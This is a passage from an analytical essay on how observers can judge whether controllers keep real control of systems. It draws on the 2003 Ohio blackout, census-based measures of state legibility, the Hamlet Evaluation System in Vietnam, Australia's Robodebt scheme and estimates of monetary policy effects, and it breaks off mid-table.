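Accurate data about FirstEnergy's grid kept flowing to AEP, MISO and PJM all afternoon. Much of the grid's condition was therefore observable in the engineers' sense, but nobody combined the data to see what was happening. An analyst at MISO had turned off automatic runs of the program that estimates the state of the grid so that he could fix an error. He forgot to turn them back on and went to lunch. When colleagues noticed, the program still failed because it treated a disconnected line elsewhere in Ohio as in service. MISO also received signals from the circuit breakers on the first FirstEnergy line to fail, but its software did not identify them as the loss of a line.

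The three major lines failed because trees had grown too tall beneath them. Their loads were acceptable, at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, and nobody's readings showed the trees. FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year, but the Task Force concluded that flights alone did not reliably show how close the trees were.

When FirstEnergy lost control depends on what counts as control. One test is whether its grid satisfied the N-1 rule. The investigators' simulations found no violation just before 15:05. After the first line failed, the grid no longer met the rule, because losing either the line that failed next or the Perry nuclear plant would have overloaded other lines. Industry rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to restore the margin, but the second line failed after 26.

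On a stricter reading, FirstEnergy lost control at 14:14, when its alarms failed, because a controller can respond only to what it can observe and these operators relied on alarms. But their screens could still show them correct data. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, which then wrote the industry's reliability rules, concludes that operators who knew about the alarm failure could have spotted the loss of the first line shortly after 15:05. On that view, FirstEnergy still had latent control but didn't know it needed to use it. Under today's European rule, if alarms count as an essential tool, FirstEnergy's grid would have entered the emergency state at 14:44, 21 minutes before the first major line failed.

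Meanwhile, recovery required disconnecting more and more customers. According to the simulations, cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand before 15:41 would have saved the main line from eastern Ohio. By 15:46, operators would have had to cut at least 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total demand. After 16:06, nothing available was likely to stop the cascade.

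The Task Force is inconsistent about the last 20 minutes. It says in one passage of its report that by 15:46 it may already have been too late for a large cut to make any difference, and in another that a cut of 1,500 megawatts at any time before the main line failed could have averted the blackout. Allison Silverstein, an adviser to the chairman of the federal energy regulator, agreed with the second passage and said the failure would have stayed "a local Ohio problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* (2004). Even in the simulation, though, the cut only brings the line down from 120% to 101% of its rating. FirstEnergy also had no automatic scheme for disconnecting customers and few switches that it could open remotely, so its staff might not have managed a cut that size in 20 minutes. The grid may have been physically controllable until 16:06, but FirstEnergy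 probably lost the ability to control it earlier.

According to NERC, the computer staff took 40 minutes to notice a problem, and even then they noticed only the server failures. The operators took more than 90 minutes to notice that the alarms had failed. On a typical day scores of routine alarms would have printed in that time, so their absence was a warning. The paper charts on the control-room wall had also gone flat, and there is no sign that any operator reported it. A harmless test alarm every five minutes would have revealed the fault by about 14:19, and a full test after the restart would have revealed it at 15:08.

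### How well a state knows its people

No government can watch every village directly. In 1998, the political scientist James Scott used the word "legibility" for how well a state can see what is happening in its own society. In many villages, rights to land used to overlap and shift. For example, everyone might be allowed to gather firewood for the family but not to sell it. Tax collectors needed simpler facts, so states drew maps and kept registers that recorded who was responsible for each plot and what it yielded.

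*The Art of Counting the Governed* (Lee and Zhang, 2013) presents a way to measure this knowledge across countries using people's ages. Lee and Zhang explain that people learn how old they are through dealings with a state, which sets ages for school, voting and military service, issues documents with a birth date, and runs schools that teach arithmetic. People who have few such dealings tend to guess, and their guesses cluster on numbers ending in 0 or 5. One Moroccan woman told a census-taker that she had nothing to estimate her age with.

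True ages form a fairly smooth curve, so each final digit should account for about 10% of the population. A simple count would favour some digits, because there are usually more people aged 20 than 29. Demographers correct for this by adding up counts from ten different starting ages. They then add up how far each digit's share is from 10% and halve the total to get the Myers index, which runs from 0 to 90. If 20% of ages ended in 0, 20% in 5 and 7.5% in each of the other digits, the index would be (10 + 10 + 8 × 2.5)/2 = 20.

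Switzerland's 2000 census scores 0.15 and France's 2006 census scores 0.32, even though the French baby boom left a large bulge in the age curve. Sierra Leone's 2004 census scores 22, which implies that at least 22% of its people gave a wrong age.

Lee and Zhang gathered about 250 scores from 84 countries. Across 49 countries, the correlation between the index and the share of births registered was −0.72, and −0.67 after they controlled for national income. Pakistan's government in 1973 knew unusually little about its people for a country of its income, while China's in 1982 and Rwanda's in 1991 knew unusually much. Rwanda's genocide came three years later, so a good score doesn't show that a state will use its knowledge well. Lee and Zhang also found that civil wars are less likely to start where the state is more present, independently of economic conditions.

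In 2017 Lee and Zhang published a larger study that explicitly uses the index as a measure of legibility. It covers 370 censuses from 1960 to 2012, according to *Lee, Zhang*, a set of Knowt study notes on the article. More legible provinces collected more tax, and more legible countries had lower infant mortality and higher literacy. Lee and Zhang call these results suggestive and do not claim that legibility caused them.

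The index can miss many cases where people don't know their ages. If people in their twenties favour odd numbers and people in their thirties favour even ones, the errors cancel out. Guesses spread evenly over all the digits don't raise the score either. A high score is therefore good evidence that people don't know their ages, but a low score only weakly suggests that they do. A census-taker who invents a village's ages can also raise the score, even if the villagers know theirs.

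Scholars also disagree about what the clustering of reported ages means. Economic historians usually read it as a sign of poor numeracy, while political scientists and social historians give more weight to state capacity and culture (A'Hearn, Delfino and Nuvolari 2022). A state may know everyone's age and still know nothing about their incomes. Contact with the state doesn't guarantee obedience either. Lee and Zhang describe Italians as constantly running into officials and rules while finding ingenious ways around them.

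### Signs an observer can use

Ages are convenient because almost every census records them, but most censuses come only once a decade. Four other signs apply to markets and infrastructure as well as to states:

| Sign | How to measure it | When it threatens control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activity unmeasured | Compare recorded activity with an independent total, such as electricity use or cash in circulation | The missing part is larger than the safety margin |
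| Age of data | Time from an event to the moment the controller reads about it | The system could leave its safe set in that time |
| Size of revisions | Compare first published figures with final ones | A typical revision is as wide as the tolerated range |
| Detection time | Plant a harmless fault, or take a known past one, and time the discovery | Discovery takes longer than the time left for correction |

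These thresholds all vary with the system's margins. In the earlier example, the outcome grew by 20% per period and the safe set ended at 5. If the latest figure is 3 but three periods old, and nobody has acted since, the outcome is now about 5.2 and already beyond recovery. MISO had this problem with old data in 2003. It monitored the grid with a tool that got its data on failed lines from a database that utilities did not have to update immediately. NERC calculates that the tool would have revealed the danger by 15:10 if the data had been current.

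Detection time is the best of the four because it tests every step between a fault occurring and a person understanding it. A tax authority could file a hundred false returns and count the days until an inspector queries them. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones, and only if staff don't know when to expect them.

### When subordinates adjust their reports

More data may not bring more control when it comes from people rather than sensors on a power line. A district official whose promotion depends on a figure has a stake in what that figure shows. The US Army's Hamlet Evaluation System, which graded the security of villages in South Vietnam, relied partly on reports from advisers who had such a stake. A headquarters may respond to unreliable figures by demanding more reports, which gives its subordinates more figures to adjust.

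The objection is sound, and the Touchette and Lloyd limit helps explain why. Their inequality depends on how much information the readings carry about the system's actual condition, not on how many readings there are. A thousand reports that would have been the same whatever had happened carry no information about that condition. *Population Census, State Legibility, and Politics of Data in China* therefore separates what the Chinese state can collect from the distortion that its bureaucracy then adds.

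An observer can measure distortion in subordinates' reports by using a second source that the subordinates do not control. Phillips compares different government records of the same schools and clinics in *Measuring State Self-Legibility in the Digital Age*. Planting faults also works, because the tester already knows the right answer. The law can also help. In *The Law of Information States*, Fahey, Lin and Zhang (2025) use cases from China and the United States to argue that dividing powers over information between levels of government is a way to regulate officials' incentives.

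Accurate information helps a controller only if the controller can act on it. According to *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), better information about taxable activity in colonial Mexico made it more attractive for the crown to replace autonomous local elites with its own agents. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), on Napoleon's land survey of France, argues that the benefits for revenue may remain local when politics is unstable. *Becoming Legible to the State* (Okunogbe 2025) finds that taxation needs enforcement as well as legibility. Phillips found that "not much" happens once a school or clinic becomes legible to its government.

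## Whether orders are carried out

A minister may know exactly how long every disabled applicant waits for a benefit and still be unable to shorten the wait, because several thousand other people would have to act first. Suppose a legislature passes a law that entitles these applicants to a decision within 30 days. The order can stop or change at every level on its way down:

| Who has the order | How it can stop or change | What an observer can check |
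|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Passes the rule but no money for extra staff | Budget for the new duty |
| Minister | Never issues the regulations, or counts a request for more documents as a "decision" | Date and wording of the regulations |
| Agency | Ranks the deadline below an older target for catching fraud | Internal instructions and staffing |
| Field office | Rejects incomplete files on day 29 to stop the clock | A sample of files |
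| Citizen | Has never heard of the right, or cannot complete the form | Share of eligible people who apply |

The field office is probably the hardest to check. If its staff reject files on day 29, just before the deadline, the agency's figures will show full compliance, even though the applicants have to start again and wait as long as before. The average wait would not reveal this, but a cluster of rejections at that point would.

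Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal hands a task to an agent who has aims of his own and knows more about the work than the principal does. In the simplest version, the agent obeys if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from disobeying

If skipping a home visit saves a caseworker $40 worth of effort and risks a $500 fine, she will make the visit only if the chance of being caught is above 8%. The principal can inspect more often, raise the fine, or hire people who would make the visits anyway. Everyone in the middle of the chain is an agent to those above and a principal to those below, so the minister depends on an agency head who has the same trouble with her own regional managers. A US agency answers to both the president and Congress, so when it disobeys one, it may be following the other's orders.

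Few people who give orders can check everything that is done. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared routine inspection to a police patrol, and complaints from the people affected to a fire alarm. They argued that Congress has good reason to prefer alarms, because other people do most of the watching. Legislators can also prescribe how an agency makes its decisions. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast describe an example in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*. In 1970 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency make rules on air pollution by informal procedures, and in 1977 it replaced these with far more intricate ones. Such procedures can let companies and campaigners object before a rule takes effect, but they also slow the agency down.

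### The arithmetic of seventy agreements

An order can also fail when nobody disobeys it. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky argued this in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal jobs project in Oakland, California. The US Economic Development Administration was to fund an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal and hire minority workers. As *The EDA in Oakland* recounts, the government had set aside the money, local people seemed to be in favour, and there was little open conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened. Pressman and Wildavsky traced this only to the everyday difficulties of getting many people to reach agreements and then keep them.

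By one count, the project needed 70 agreements. If each had a 95% chance of being reached, and the chances were independent, the project's chance of success would be 0.95^70, or about 3%. If each had a 99% chance, the project's chance would be about 49%. For the project to have a 90% chance, each agreement would need a chance of about 99.85%.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that these figures make the success of any government programme look too unlikely, because they treat agreements as independent and attempted only once. Officials can try again after a refusal, combine several agreements into one negotiation, first win over people whose support will bring in others, or cut the policy down so that it needs fewer agreements. The table gives illustrative numbers for each tactic.

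| What officials do | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| Seek 70 agreements once, at 95% each | 3% |
| Try a second time wherever the first attempt fails | 84% |
| Bundle the 70 into 10 packages, at 95% each | 60% |
| Win the first 10 at 95%, after which the other 60 rise to 99.5% | 44% |
| Cut the policy down to 20 agreements, at 95% each | 36% |

Trying again after a refusal helps most, but it takes time and works only if the refusal was partly bad luck, so it won't help with a landowner who refuses on principle.

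Alexander (1989) re-examined the model and concluded that its probabilities had no empirical basis and that it fits only one special case of how governments carry out a policy. He also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on one another, the reverse of what the independence assumption implies. Without that assumption, if each of 70 agreements has a 95% chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all of them could be anywhere from zero to 95%. It is zero if the failures are spread out so that at least one always occurs, and 95% if they all occur together, for instance because one mayor decides everything.

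A long chain of approvals is weak evidence that a government cannot get its orders carried out. An observer would learn more by tracking a sample of orders and counting how many are carried out as issued.

### Watching an agency respond

Another way to test obedience is to see whether an agency's behaviour changes when politicians change their minds. Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, did this for seven US agencies in the late Carter and early Reagan years. They tracked each agency's output over time and looked for shifts after a new appointment, a budget change, a new law, a reorganisation or a signal from Congress.

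A common method for data like these, which the statisticians George Box and George Tiao published in 1975, estimates both the size and the delay of a response. Suppose an agency carries out 100 inspections a month until a new head arrives who wants fewer. The fitted equation might be

effect this month = 0.7 × effect last month − 12

Inspections fall by 12 in the first month and by a total of 20.4 after two months, which is just over half of the eventual fall of 40. The agency ends up at 60 inspections a month. If the first number in the equation were 0.95 instead of 0.7, and the second were 2 instead of 12, the fall would still level off at 40, but half of it would take 14 months. A minister who judged the results after three months might wrongly conclude that the agency was ignoring her.

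Wood and Waterman found that all seven agencies responded to political influence. Appointments mattered most, and in five of the agencies output shifted immediately after a change of leadership. Budgets, laws, reorganisations and signals from Congress mattered less. This is good evidence against the view that career officials just wait for politicians to leave.

The data are weaker evidence that the politicians got what they wanted. Agencies can raise their inspection count by visiting easy sites, and a shift in the right direction may still be far too small. Ronald Reagan took office with unusually strong views on regulation, so the years studied may show agencies at their most responsive. Because an appointment, a budget and a law often come within months of each other, it is not always possible to separate their effects.

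Wood's own earlier work contains the best-known exception. In 1988 he applied the Box-Tiao method to the EPA's enforcement of clean-air rules between 1977 and 1985. Reagan wanted lighter regulation, but elected politicians turned out to have limited influence over the agency despite their formal authority. Its staff knew the work better than the politicians did, believed in it, and had substantial resources to continue it. At times enforcement even moved in the opposite direction from what a simple chain of command would predict.

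Appointing more loyalists to an agency to make it follow orders can damage its ability to carry out any order. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had two or three times as many political appointees as other agencies of its size, and its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was widely condemned as incompetent.

Wood and Waterman considered it settled that elected institutions can control the bureaucracy, and called for research into what helps or limits that control. *Testing the Theoretical Determinants of Political Control* reports that little progress followed, probably because such research needs data on many things at once, including an agency's expertise, its outside supporters and the independence of its budget. To judge whether a particular agency would obey a particular government, an observer still has to look at how that agency has behaved.

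### Measuring the reach of a whole state

Comparing countries requires something broader than one agency's inspections. In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and "to implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". A medieval king could execute a courtier on a whim but could not have collected income tax from every household. A modern government usually has weak despotic power and strong infrastructural power.

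Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, tried to measure something close to infrastructural power. They define state capacity as the ability to perform the core functions of a modern state, and divide it into the capacity to raise revenue, to use force and to administer. They collected 21 indicators for 1960 to 2015, covering up to 163 countries a year. Some are statistics, such as tax revenue as a share of the economy, soldiers per thousand people and the frequency of censuses. Others are expert ratings, such as how impartially officials apply the law.

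None of these is capacity itself, so Hanson and Sigman treat capacity as a hidden quantity that affects them all. For each indicator, in each country and year,

indicator = constant + weight × capacity + error

The constants, weights and capacities are unknown, so a computer searches through combinations of them and returns a range of plausible scores for each country, based on how well each combination fits the data and on mild starting assumptions. The method works with missing data, which is essential because the typical country has data on only 12 of the 21 indicators in a given year.

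Hanson and Sigman expected the three dimensions to be closely linked, and tested this by running the calculation with one, two and three hidden quantities. Only the version with one worked consistently. They take this as a sign that states good at taxing tend to be good at the rest. The combined score correlates at 0.83 with the quality of a country's statistics and at 0.81 with ratings of its bureaucracy, but at only 0.26 with the number of soldiers per thousand people and 0.03 with the number of police. They suggest that weak states may hire more security forces because they are weak.

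Hanson and Sigman's most direct check on whether orders are carried out uses an experiment by other economists, who sent ten undeliverable letters to each of 159 countries and waited for the post offices to return them. About 60% came back, after an average of 228 days. Even after adjusting for national income, Hanson and Sigman found that countries one point higher in state capacity, on a scale from about −2.3 to 3, had a return rate about 21 percentage points higher and a wait 69 days shorter. A letter with a bad address works like a planted fault, because the sender knows what the rules require and the postal worker has no reason to think anyone is watching.

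Brambor and colleagues (2020), in *The Lay of the Land*, object that scholars often infer a state's capacity from what it does and what results. A government that could vaccinate every child but chooses not to would then look incapable. Hanson and Sigman share this worry, so they leave out school enrolment and infant mortality. They keep tax revenue, though they acknowledge that in capable states it partly reflects a political choice. Latent control raises the same problem, which is hard to avoid with any measure based on behaviour.

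Even a perfect capacity score would not show who gives the orders. Hanson and Sigman deliberately exclude how a country makes its decisions. They are reassured that Singapore, which is not usually considered a full democracy, ranks among the top 25, because this suggests that the score is not inadvertently measuring democracy. Tax offices and police forces that work well for an elected cabinet would also work well for the generals who overthrew it. High capacity can even weaken elected leaders, as the EPA's resources did when its staff disagreed with the president. A score for a whole country also cannot show which of its agencies has stopped following orders. The data end in 2015, according to QoG's *Hanson & Sigman State Capacity Index*, a page from the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, so they are of little use for judging a government in 2026.

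### Grading the hamlets of South Vietnam

In Vietnam, the United States tried to measure whether a government's authority reached individual settlements while an armed rival was also giving orders. The Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967 at the request of the US defence secretary. Every month, an American adviser in each district graded its hamlets, typically about 36, on military, political, economic and social criteria, and computers in Saigon compiled the results. Belcher, in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, calls the advisers "embodied sensors" because their job was to turn what they saw of village life into machine-readable data.

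In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) investigated for the US Army whether advisers exaggerated progress when they graded hamlets. From August 1967 their teams visited 40 districts, where students from Saigon interviewed people in the hamlets. The researchers compared the advisers' grades with ratings from villagers, hamlet chiefs and their own analysts. They found the grades reasonably reliable for trends in security and less clearly so for development, with no evidence that advisers were inflating them or that they drifted upwards over an adviser's tour. They still recommended that the army assess its advisers on candour and accuracy rather than on progress.

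Pool and colleagues claimed only that the system was reliable, meaning that different observers gave similar answers. Small Wars Journal has since claimed that independent studies confirmed it was both valid and reliable, but Pool and colleagues considered validity impossible to prove, because nobody had a true measure of control to compare the grades with. An adviser and a hamlet chief could agree and both be wrong, especially if the adviser had got his information from the chief.

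In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, the political scientists Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) later used the grades to study how control related to violence. They found that the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, killed selected individuals mainly where they had the upper hand but not full control. The government and the Americans used indiscriminate violence mainly where the insurgents were most dominant. Civilians suffered less violence in the most contested areas than in either of these. A village may be quiet because its people obey the government, because they obey the insurgents, or because neither side yet knows whom to kill, so counting violent incidents would be a poor way to find out where control was in dispute.

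The hamlet grades were better than that, but they measured something narrower than obedience. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) uses a version that rates more than 10,000 hamlets by the presence and activity of Viet Cong military units nearby. A hamlet that the insurgents had left could have counted as under government control even if officials collected no tax and enforced no law there. Because the grades may have been inflated, the paper compares hamlets only with one another. These comparisons hold if every adviser was equally optimistic, but the overall share of hamlets under government control, which US officials most wanted to know, would be too high.

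The grades did the most harm when commanders acted on them. By 1969 a computer was combining the answers to 169 questions into a security score from 1 to 5, with 5 the most secure, and rounding it to a whole number before printing. Air force planners used the printed number as one factor in choosing where to bomb. A hamlet at 3.49 appeared as a 3 and one at 3.51 as a 4. Hamlets on either side of a cutoff had been so similar beforehand that Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, could treat the rounding almost as a lottery. They found that hamlets just below a cutoff were significantly more likely to have bombs fall near them.

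Compared with no bombing, the average amount of bombing raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points (the average chance was 38%). It also lowered the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. Tax collection is a much more direct measure of whether orders are carried out than the absence of guerrillas, and by that measure the air strikes reduced the control they were supposed to create. The worse security then lowered the hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely.

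Kocher and colleagues had found the same pattern with other methods. Among hamlets that the insurgents fully controlled in July 1969, 74% of those bombed in September were still under full insurgent control in December, against 51% of the rest. Kocher and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that bombs fell where the insurgents were already gaining, but Dell and Querubin doubt their method because part of it relied on earlier insurgent activity. Dell and Querubin's own comparison at the cutoffs avoids this weakness and supports the same conclusion.

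By 1971 the system rated most hamlets as under government control. Four years later South Vietnam fell to North Vietnam's regular army. The ratings may have been roughly right about the guerrillas in 1971, but they did not cover an invasion after the Americans had left.

### Robodebt

Australia is a wealthy democracy with a professional civil service, and it would do well on almost any index of state capacity. From 2015 to 2019, its government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to claim money that hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients did not owe. In July 2023, a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called it a "crude and cruel mechanism". At first, the scheme seems to have been out of its operators' control.

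Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only annual totals. The scheme spread each person's earnings evenly across the year and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. Her total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. She would receive a debt notice unless she could produce old payslips to show otherwise. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand, while the scheme at its height generated about 20,000 letters a week.

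Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that the plan was inconsistent with the law. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, received a brief noting that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards stated that no legislation was necessary. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejects the finding. The Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, head of the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

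Outsiders also raised the alarm. Newspapers carried complaints about false debts from the end of 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The department kept using the method for everyone else. It did not appeal against this or his later rulings, so no higher body considered the question. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that the scheme was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version.

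Litigation ended the scheme after two women brought cases in the Federal Court in 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The government asked its chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, for an opinion, and on 24 September he confirmed that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Eight weeks later, on 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts this way. The court declared one of the women's debts invalid the following week. In 2021, the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid.

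Whether this was a loss of control depends on who was supposed to control what. If ministers and the heads of the two departments were supposed to ensure that debts were lawful, they had latent control, because they had a working instrument and left it unused for over four years. They had authority over the scheme and could get advice on it whenever they asked. When they finally told the agency to stop relying on averages alone, it stopped. The order would presumably have worked just as well in March 2017, when Carney made his first ruling, or before the first letter went out.

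Wood and Waterman's test would also have shown that the agency was obedient. Ministers wanted savings from the benefits budget, and the Department of Human Services pursued them vigorously. According to the Commission, senior officials kept quiet about the law partly because they knew what their minister wanted. Simple principal-agent models focus on a different danger, an agent who shirks.

Cabinet as a whole was in a worse position than Morrison or Campbell because it had the authority to reject the proposal but lacked the information that would have given it a reason to. Better inquiry could have supplied that information, so Cabinet's control was also latent, but its members had less reason than Morrison or Campbell to know that they needed to use that control.

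Parliament comes closest to a real loss of control. It had ordered the agency to assess income fortnight by fortnight, and the agency failed to do so for more than four years. In 2017 a Senate committee recommended that the government suspend the scheme until it had fixed the unfairness in its procedures, but the committee had no power to enforce this and the government carried on. Parliament as a whole could have legislated, but the government had a majority in the lower house. Parliament's order eventually took effect because two people sued.

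## Whether policy instruments still move outcomes

People may carry out an order in full without changing the outcome it was meant to change. At 11:00 on 16 September 1992 the British authorities raised their main interest rate from 10% to 12%, and the big commercial banks soon followed, according to the Bank of England's *Operation of monetary policy* (1992). The increase was meant to lift the pound off the lowest exchange rate that Britain had promised to allow, but the pound stayed at that rate.

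Gain is how much an outcome changes when the controller changes its instrument by one unit. If raising the interest rate by one point lowers inflation by half a point, the gain is −0.5. An instrument with a gain of zero is useless, but a small gain may still be enough if the controller can move the instrument a long way without unacceptable side effects.

Estimating gain from how the instrument and the outcome moved together in the past can give a completely wrong answer when somebody is steering the system.

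### Friedman's thermostat

In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more oil on colder days, but the indoor temperature stays the same. Someone who compares oil use with indoor temperature will find no relation and may wrongly conclude that the furnace doesn't heat the house. Economists call this trap Friedman's thermostat. *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, quotes Milton Friedman as writing that the US Federal Reserve seemed to have acquired, around 1985, the thermostat it had long sought. John Kareken and Robert Solow had pointed out the same problem in 1963.

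Suppose a central bank wants inflation at 2%. Inflation stays there if the interest rate is 5% and nothing disturbs the economy, and raising the rate by one point lowers inflation by half a point in the same year. The table shows five years of disturbances for a bank that offsets them fully, a cautious bank that responds half as much, and a bank that responds fully but whose interest rate no longer affects inflation.

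| Year | Disturbance's push on inflation | Full response: rate, inflation | Half response: rate, inflation | Broken instrument: rate, inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5%, 2% | 5%, 2% | 5%, 2% |
| 2 | +2 | 9%, 2% | 7%, 3% | 9%, 4% |
| 3 | −1 | 3%, 2% | 4%, 1.5% | 3%, 1% |
| 4 | +1 | 7%, 2% | 6%, 2.5% | 7%, 3% |
| 5 | −2 | 1%, 2% | 3%, 1% | 1%, 0% |

With the full response, inflation never moves, so the comparison gives a gain of zero when the true gain is −0.5. (Strictly, the correlation is undefined when inflation is constant, but random measurement error would make it about zero.) With the half response, inflation is high when the rate is high, and a line through the five points has a slope of +0.5, which has the wrong sign. The broken instrument also gives a slope of +0.5, so nobody could use the slope alone to distinguish a cautious bank with a working instrument from a vigorous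 bank with a broken one.

In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a controller that held a variable near its target against random disturbances. It worked well enough that the disturbances varied 23 times as much as the variable's distance from its target. The controller's output directly affected the variable, but the correlation between the two was only 0.002. The output's correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, although the controller could not sense the disturbance directly. Kennaway stresses that more data does not solve this problem.

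If an outcome stays steady while the instrument moves almost exactly against a disturbance, somebody is probably in control. But the observer also needs evidence that the disturbance would have moved the outcome if nobody had acted. A bank that raised its rate whenever it rained could show much the same pattern without controlling anything.

The link between the Federal Reserve's interest rate and economic activity became harder to find in the data after the early 1980s. This could mean that the instrument had weakened or that the Fed had become better at using it. Macro Market Musings (2011), an economics blog, favours the second explanation, citing work by Jean Boivin and Marc Giannoni.

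### Changes made for unrelated reasons

The solution is to look only at times when the controller changed the instrument for reasons unrelated to where the outcome was heading. Suppose the bank with the full response raises its rate by an extra two points one year to protect its currency. Inflation falls from 2% to 1%, which gives the correct gain of −0.5. If the instrument were broken, the extra two points would not change inflation.

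Some controllers can test an instrument by changing it at random. A tax office can choose at random which firms to audit and compare their payments with those of the rest to see whether audits still increase payments. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country and is unlikely to set it at random, so economists search its past rate changes for ones that are nearly as useful as random changes.

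Romer and Romer (2004), in *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks*, did this for the Federal Reserve between 1969 and 1996. They began with the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight and which the Fed steers. Because this rate also moves for other reasons, they used minutes, transcripts and internal memos to work out what rate the Fed's policy committee intended before and after each meeting. Then they estimated how the committee usually responded to its staff's forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment. The rest of each change is the monetary shock:

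shock = intended change − usual response to the forecasts

If the committee would usually have responded to the forecasts by raising the rate 0.75 points, but raised it only 0.25, the shock is −0.5 and counts as a loosening even though the rate went up. Romer and Romer found a run of such cases in 1977 and 1978, when the Fed was raising its rate by less than it normally would have, given its forecasts. Shocks came from changes in the committee's goals and its theories of inflation, from politics, and from concern about the dollar. The usual response to forecasts explained only 28% of the variation in intended rate changes, and the rest was left as shocks to study.

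The method depends on whether the staff forecasts captured what the committee knew about the future. If they did, the method doesn't need to account separately for everything else the Fed was watching. Cochrane (2004), in *Comments on “A new measure of monetary shocks”*, had thought the forecasts were "just a staff-amusement exercise", but found strong historical evidence that they were important.

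Within about two years of a shock of one percentage point, industrial production was 4.3% lower than it would otherwise have been. Prices hardly changed for 22 months, then fell, and were 5.9% lower after four years (uncertainty range 3.7% to 8.0%). When Romer and Romer used changes in the actual funds rate instead, prices seemed to rise slightly after a tightening, with a range after four years from a fall of 1.4% to a rise of 3.3%. Someone relying on the actual rate would have concluded that the Fed had little influence on prices or pushed them the wrong way, as with the cautious bank in the table.

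### How large the effects are

Later disputes have mostly been about the size of these effects. Coibion (2011), in *Are the Effects of Monetary Policy Shocks Big or Small?*, compared the Romers' method with the standard one, which uses the actual funds rate and assumes that the economy doesn't respond to it within the month. The estimated fall in industrial production was 0.7% with the standard method and 4.3% with the Romers', and the estimated rise in unemployment was 0.16 percentage points with the standard method and 0.93 with the Romers'.

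Coibion found that much of the larger estimate came from two swings in 1980, when the funds rate fell rapidly in the spring and rose rapidly in the autumn. Leaving out the spring episode reduced the estimated effects by about a third, and leaving out the autumn one halved them. The estimates also grew with the number of past months included in the equation. Taking this into account, he settled on a fall in production of 2% to 3% and a rise in unemployment of about half a point. The Romers had made a similar check, leaving out October 1979 to May 1981, and still found a fall of 3.4%. The instrument affects output on all these estimates, but whether it appears strong enough may depend on which one is used.

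*Does Monetary Policy Matter?* (Romer and Romer, 2023) uses the Fed's records from 1946 to 2016 to identify times when the economy was running at a normal level but the Fed decided that inflation was too high and accepted the risk of a recession to reduce it. It also identifies the reverse, when the Fed accepted the risk of inflation to reduce unemployment. Romer and Romer found nine cases of the first kind and one of the second, in January 1972. On average, a tightening raised unemployment by 1.6 percentage points after 27 months and lowered output by 4.4% after nine quarters. It eventually lowered inflation by about 1.5 percentage points, but this estimate was less precise and varied more between episodes.

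None of the ten shocks came after December 1988. The Fed produced few tests of its instrument while it was steering smoothly, so by 2016 the newest evidence was 28 years old. Romer and Romer tentatively identified another shock in July 2022 and expected substantial falls in output and inflation over the next two years. Inflation did fall, but the US economy kept growing through 2023 and unemployment stayed below 4%. Other forces, such as recovering supply chains, were acting at the same time, so this doesn't prove that the instrument had weakened. SUERF's *Transmission of US monetary policy to the labour market*, which used data up to mid-2023, concluded that policy was still affecting unemployment, with the usual lag.

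Some economists instead measure how financial markets react in the minutes around a Fed announcement, which isolates the surprise in it. But these surprises are tiny, typically about 0.05 percentage points, and markets may be reacting to what the announcement reveals about the economy rather than to the rate itself.

### Reading a null result

Researchers often report that a policy had "no significant effect". This means only that the range of uncertainty around their estimate includes zero. To judge whether an instrument has failed, an observer has to compare the whole range with the effect the controller needs.

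The control claim determines how large an effect the policy instrument must have. Suppose the worst disturbance on the list would push inflation to 4%, and the tolerated range ends at 3%. The bank must then be able to lower inflation by one percentage point, using the largest rate rise whose side effects are acceptable. The table shows how to interpret four possible estimates of that rise's effect on inflation.

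| Estimated reduction in inflation, in points | What it suggests |
|---|---|
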